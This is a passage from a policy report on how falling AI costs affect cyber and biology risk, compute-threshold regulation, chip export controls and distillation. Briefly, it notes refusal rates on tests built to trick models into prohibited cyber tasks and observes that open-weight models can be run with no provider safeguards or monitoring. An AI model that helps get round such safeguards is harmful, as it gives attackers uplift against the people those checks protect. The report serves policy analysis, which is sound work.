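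With price no longer much of an obstacle, the main barrier is the provider's control over the model. AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards off, but the public gets it with them on. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on tests designed to trick the model into helping with prohibited cyber tasks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits and wider monitoring to accounts it considers high-risk. These controls cover only models that OpenAI runs itself. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one of them could match the Zero Energy result in the first half of 2027, and anyone with the right hardware could then run it without safeguards.

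### Free access and no clear effect in biology

In biology, by contrast, a randomised trial found that AI made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports the trial, in which one group of the 153 participants could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed all the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group.

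The participants did not pay for the AI, so the trial effectively tests what happens when the price falls to zero. Most people in both groups failed, and the obstacle for these models and these tasks was practical skill rather than money.

The result is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. Only four or five people in each group completed all the tasks, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The models are also more than a year old.

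Other studies have had mixed results. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which models without safeguards helped substantially with harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon, while earlier studies had found little or no effect. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts on a written test of troubleshooting virology procedures. A model can evidently identify what went wrong in an experiment without enabling a beginner to carry it out. People with laboratory training might gain more from the same advice, but the trial did not include them.

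### What incident counts can detect

Epoch AI checked whether cheaper and better AI had already caused a wave of cyberattacks and found that recorded incidents had stayed flat since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents this as evidence on whether advancing cyber capabilities are affecting people's lives.

A flat count rules out a large, sudden rise in incidents that victims notice and report. But it can miss undiscovered intrusions, and it does not show whether attacks have become more damaging. Attackers might also use AI to do the same work with fewer people, which would save them money without raising the count. If AI helped both attackers and defenders, the effects could cancel out.

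Timing also limits the finding, which Epoch AI published by early October 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. More importantly, Fable 5 is a closed model whose developer can refuse requests and suspend accounts. If proliferation is the danger, the rise should come later, once open-weight models catch up. The data so far are therefore a better test of whether a powerful closed model leads to immediate harm than of whether cheap copies do.

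British officials have also seen no surge in attacks, although they expect one. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. That was still the case in November, when NCSC head Richard Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months.

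The evidence of AI's influence is stronger for phishing, in which attackers trick people into handing over passwords or money. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI very likely contributed to its recent growth, and they cite an industry report that found a 32% rise in attacks on people's accounts and identities in the first half of 2025. They think AI played a limited part in the growth of data theft, probably secondary to other causes. This is consistent with the idea that cheap capability first does harm in attacks that require only words, though it could equally reflect what models could do at the time.

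### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders pay the same falling prices as attackers, and they can search their own software for flaws first. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Each fix protects everyone who installs it, so a defender's spending can go further than an attacker's.

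AI companies can widen this advantage by giving defenders better tools. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes an OpenAI programme that lets some members use GPT-5.6-Cyber. This model answered 95% of test requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol. This works only while the provider controls who uses the model.

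Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, thinks attackers will still benefit more for now, because they can use AI more freely. An attacker can accept a tool that often fails, while a hospital or power company has to be sure that an automated tool won't break something important, and there are no standard ways to check this. Fixes also take time to install, and a published fix can show attackers where to look in systems that don't have it yet, so record numbers of fixes mainly help organisations that update quickly. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience.

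In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) gives another reason to think open-weight models are less of a threat than they appear, which is that frontier models are also rapidly becoming cheaper at every level of performance. He seems to be thinking mainly of competition between companies, but the point has some bearing on safety. If closed models are cheap enough, most customers have little reason to leave a monitored service, and open-weight developers have less income to fund catching up. Stewart notes that six leading Chinese AI companies, in an industry that relies heavily on open weights, together earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But people who choose an open-weight model to avoid being monitored will not switch to a monitored one just because it is cheaper.

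## Rules based on computing power as costs fall (2023 to 2026)

Governments cannot watch everyone who downloads a model, so most rules on advanced AI apply to the companies that train models and the chips they use. Many of these rules use a fixed threshold of computing power. As methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computing power, so the threshold becomes a less reliable measure of danger.

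### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance from the planned size of the model and the amount of training text, but can't test the model until it exists. More compute has generally produced more capable models. Compute is also easier to control than algorithms, which can be copied for free. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four practical reasons for regulating compute: large data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, officials can count the chips, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

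A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. These are the main ones:

| Rule | Threshold | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | The Commerce Department removed most of it in November 2026 |

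The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses a "systemic risk", which the developer must assess and reduce. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. California counts compute from later fine-tuning, as well as from the original training run, toward its threshold, and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

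### How a fixed threshold erodes

If algorithmic progress continues at threefold a year, a cautious estimate, a capability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP will need about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 3.7 × 10²³ after three. An equally capable model would then fall far below the EU's threshold. At sixfold a year, the figure after three years is 4.6 × 10²².

This had already happened by the end of 2024. By the estimate given earlier, DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a third of the EU threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, almost four times the threshold. Yet Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, judge that Meta's model performs comparably to DeepSeek-V3 or worse. A rule based on training compute alone would apply the stricter duties only to Meta's model.

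At the same time, more and more models exceed any fixed threshold, because developers keep spending more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, up from about 30 and two in April 2025. The forecast assumes that total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, that 30% to 40% of it goes to training models for release, and that this share is divided among models of different sizes as it was from 2017 to 2023. EU law could cover fewer models, since some are never offered in Europe, or more, if companies that modify a model also take on duties.

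So a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional, while missing more and more that can do what exceptional models once did. Moving the threshold cannot solve both problems. The table starts from a year in which the largest training run uses 10²⁵ FLOP. It assumes threefold algorithmic progress a year and 4.5-fold annual growth in the largest runs, the middle of the range that Kumar and Manning cite.

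| Year | Compute needed for the original capability | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 9.1 × 10²⁶ |

A regulator worried about unknown abilities in the newest models would have to raise the computing-power threshold every year, while one worried about a capability that is dangerous in anyone's hands would have to lower it. After three years, their thresholds would differ by a factor of about 2,500.

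### Capability that training compute leaves out

Distillation weakens the link further, because the stronger model's training compute does not normally count towards the total for the model trained to imitate it. DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train the original model. At that ratio, a copy of a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though the ratio comes from one small model released in 2019. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so it can change what a model does without noticeably changing the total.

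A developer can also train a smaller model and spend more on inference, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this threatens rules based on training compute, because a model below the threshold might become as powerful as those above it. Tadepalli cites an estimate of the trade-off between training and inference compute, which implies that a developer could match a model trained on 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with one trained on 5 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold, by paying about ten times as much per answer. If the price of inference fell five- to 13-fold a year, the decline would offset that extra cost in 11 to 17 months.

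Ord notes that a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the inference compute without a lot of further research. Pistillo and Villalobos point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) that the rate at which inference can replace training may differ between tasks. That makes it hard to write a single threshold for training and inference. Such a threshold would also depend on how each customer uses the model, which the developer may not know during training. Ord suggests that regulators might keep a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and add a second, lower one, but he still regards inference as a big challenge for this kind of rule.

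### The case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. The safeguards a developer needs then depend on tests and risk assessments. On this view, some errors are acceptable. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer loses some time on notices and tests.

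Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published a well-known critique that same year. She wrote that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and expected thresholds written into law to fail. Pistillo and Villalobos accept much of the criticism but reply that no other measure makes it so easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, and they propose ways to close the loopholes.

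The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Heim and Koessler never proposed compute as the only test. Hooker's argument is strongest against the filter's other error, missing a dangerous model, which becomes more common every year. As Sanderson and colleagues put it, a record amount of training compute is still enough to reach the frontier, but it is less necessary than it was. A threshold therefore remains useful for finding the first model with a new capability, but is much less useful for finding the cheaper models that follow, which matter most for proliferation.

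### Controls on chips

A threshold only affects developers who obey the law. Export controls are meant to deny computing power to developers beyond the law's reach. The United States has gradually extended its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, though with some reversals, mainly to limit what Chinese companies can obtain. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In May, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026).

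Chinese companies could still rent chips in data centres that other firms owned. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

Under the rule described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure combining a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic.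 The limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers.

An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 15,800 TPP, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. The H800 chips that DeepSeek used have the same rating, and 760 of them would complete DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months. A Chinese company could in principle train a model of that size remotely without passing the limit. Like a FLOP threshold, the limit will also become less restrictive as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, 760 chips will do next year what takes about 2,300 today.

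The same rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export classification for model weights. The United States has tightened its control over chips while dropping a control on trained models, which can spread much faster than chips.

### Which improvements need large amounts of compute

Chip controls would work better if new methods helped only developers with a lot of compute. Sanderson and colleagues compared well-known methods by their compute-equivalent gain, meaning the compute an older method needs divided by what the new one needs for the same performance. The largest gains came from methods that work best at scale. They estimated gains of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer, 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts designs and about 5- to 7-fold for sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Rotary embeddings, a way of representing word order,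 and layer normalisation, which stabilises training, help at any scale and gave gains of about 1.7-fold each.

They then trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention needed almost twice the compute of the standard design in the smaller model and about the same in the larger one. Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and a faster implementation of attention together gave a 3.5-fold gain in the smaller model and a 1.8-fold gain in the larger one.

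The experiments only partly support the distinction. None of the scale-dependent methods beat the standard design at either size, so the evidence for their large gains comes from other researchers' published results. The methods that supposedly help equally at any scale helped much less in the larger model. Both models were also tiny by current standards.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that chip controls slow progress but cannot stop it. Their figures suggest a further reason, which is that a restricted company can still use some methods that need a lot of compute. They say mixture-of-experts designs help most above about 10²³ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3, which uses one, was trained with almost 30 times that much compute despite American controls. Companies with more chips keep one advantage even with methods that work at any scale, because they can run more experiments to find them.

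### Delay or prevention

If a control cuts a developer's compute k-fold, and algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed g-fold a year, the developer reaches each capability later by

t = ln(k) / ln(g)

years. This assumes that its supply of chips stays at the lower level and that it benefits fully from new methods.

| Cut in compute | Delay at 3-fold progress a year | Delay at 6-fold | Delay at 10-fold |
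|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 10-fold | 25 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 100-fold | 50 months | 31 months | 24 months |

Even a very severe cut delays a capability by a few years at most. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If each release starts three months behind the best closed models and those models improve steadily, the longer interval would widen the gap just before the next release from nine months to 15.

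That would give defenders useful extra time if no other developer released an equally good open-weight model in the meantime. The controls don't affect models that people have already downloaded, and they give restricted companies a strong reason to look for more efficient methods. In late November, Moonshot's rival Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion.

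### Action against distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to stop competitors from training on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. A provider can look for accounts that send unusual numbers of requests, block them, and withhold the model's full reasoning, which is especially useful for training. These efforts seem to have had some effect. The Business Times reports that Z.ai had planned to release a larger model, GLM-5.5, in November but delayed it, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The report relies on anonymous sources, and Z.ai did not immediately comment.

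In September 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and others of mishandling user data in connection with distillation. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial reason to accuse them. China's commerce ministry said that American officials' claims of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

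Blocking distillation counters the access effect more directly than a compute threshold does, because it can make a latecomer pay for more of its own training. But a provider can only protect its own service. Once a strong open-weight model is available, anyone can distil it in private.

### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

Regulators could define the threshold relative to the frontier. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. This would keep the workload manageable. But if the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, a record-setting model would drop out of scope after about 18 months, even if it is still dangerous.

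Lowering the threshold as methods improve would keep such models in scope, but would also mean regulating much smaller developers. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, a run of 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP costs about $700,000, which a start-up or a well-funded university group could afford. Regulators would also have to agree on the rate of algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI estimates at anywhere from two- to fiftyfold a year. A separate threshold for a particular field helps only a little. The 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times what AlphaFold needed.

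Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute thresholds do. Sanderson and colleagues think such tests may be workable for narrow abilities, but see no accepted way to base a legal trigger on general ones. Tests also come after training, and their results depend on how much inference compute the testers allow. Someone must decide which of the many new models to test, and Heim and Koessler would use compute thresholds to do this.

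Governments could instead place duties on the largest developers, whatever the size of each model. Pilz and colleagues favour this approach because large investors will probably discover most dangerous capabilities first, but they say it addresses the worst risks only "for a time" because of the access effect. A revenue test like California's has the same weakness, and a small company can publish weights as easily as a large one.

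Cloud providers, which own much of the world's AI computing power, could check who their customers are and shut down harmful models. The United States already requires exporters who want to sell H200-class chips to China to describe the buyer's customer checks and list intended remote users in certain countries, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Intermediaries make such checks harder. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of Alibaba. Falling costs also make the checks harder, because a smaller training run looks more like ordinary business use, and someone who runs a model on their own machine doesn't need a cloud provider.

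Pilz and colleagues' remaining proposal is to use the time before capabilities spread to prepare for it. Leading developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results to governments, and both would prepare defences before others caught up. Developers may not do this unprompted, so governments might have to pay for the work or require it. Some defences also need legal permission or raise privacy problems, for example if protecting people from manipulation means reading their messages. Developers would also have to avoid publishing model weights, because that would shorten their head start.

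How well this works depends on the kind of harm. A better model may not produce a cure for a biological weapon in time, so Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders, which remain useful however cheap the models become. A cyberattack needs no such materials, so defenders have to find the flaws a new model can exploit, fix them, and get the fixes installed before open-weight models catch up.
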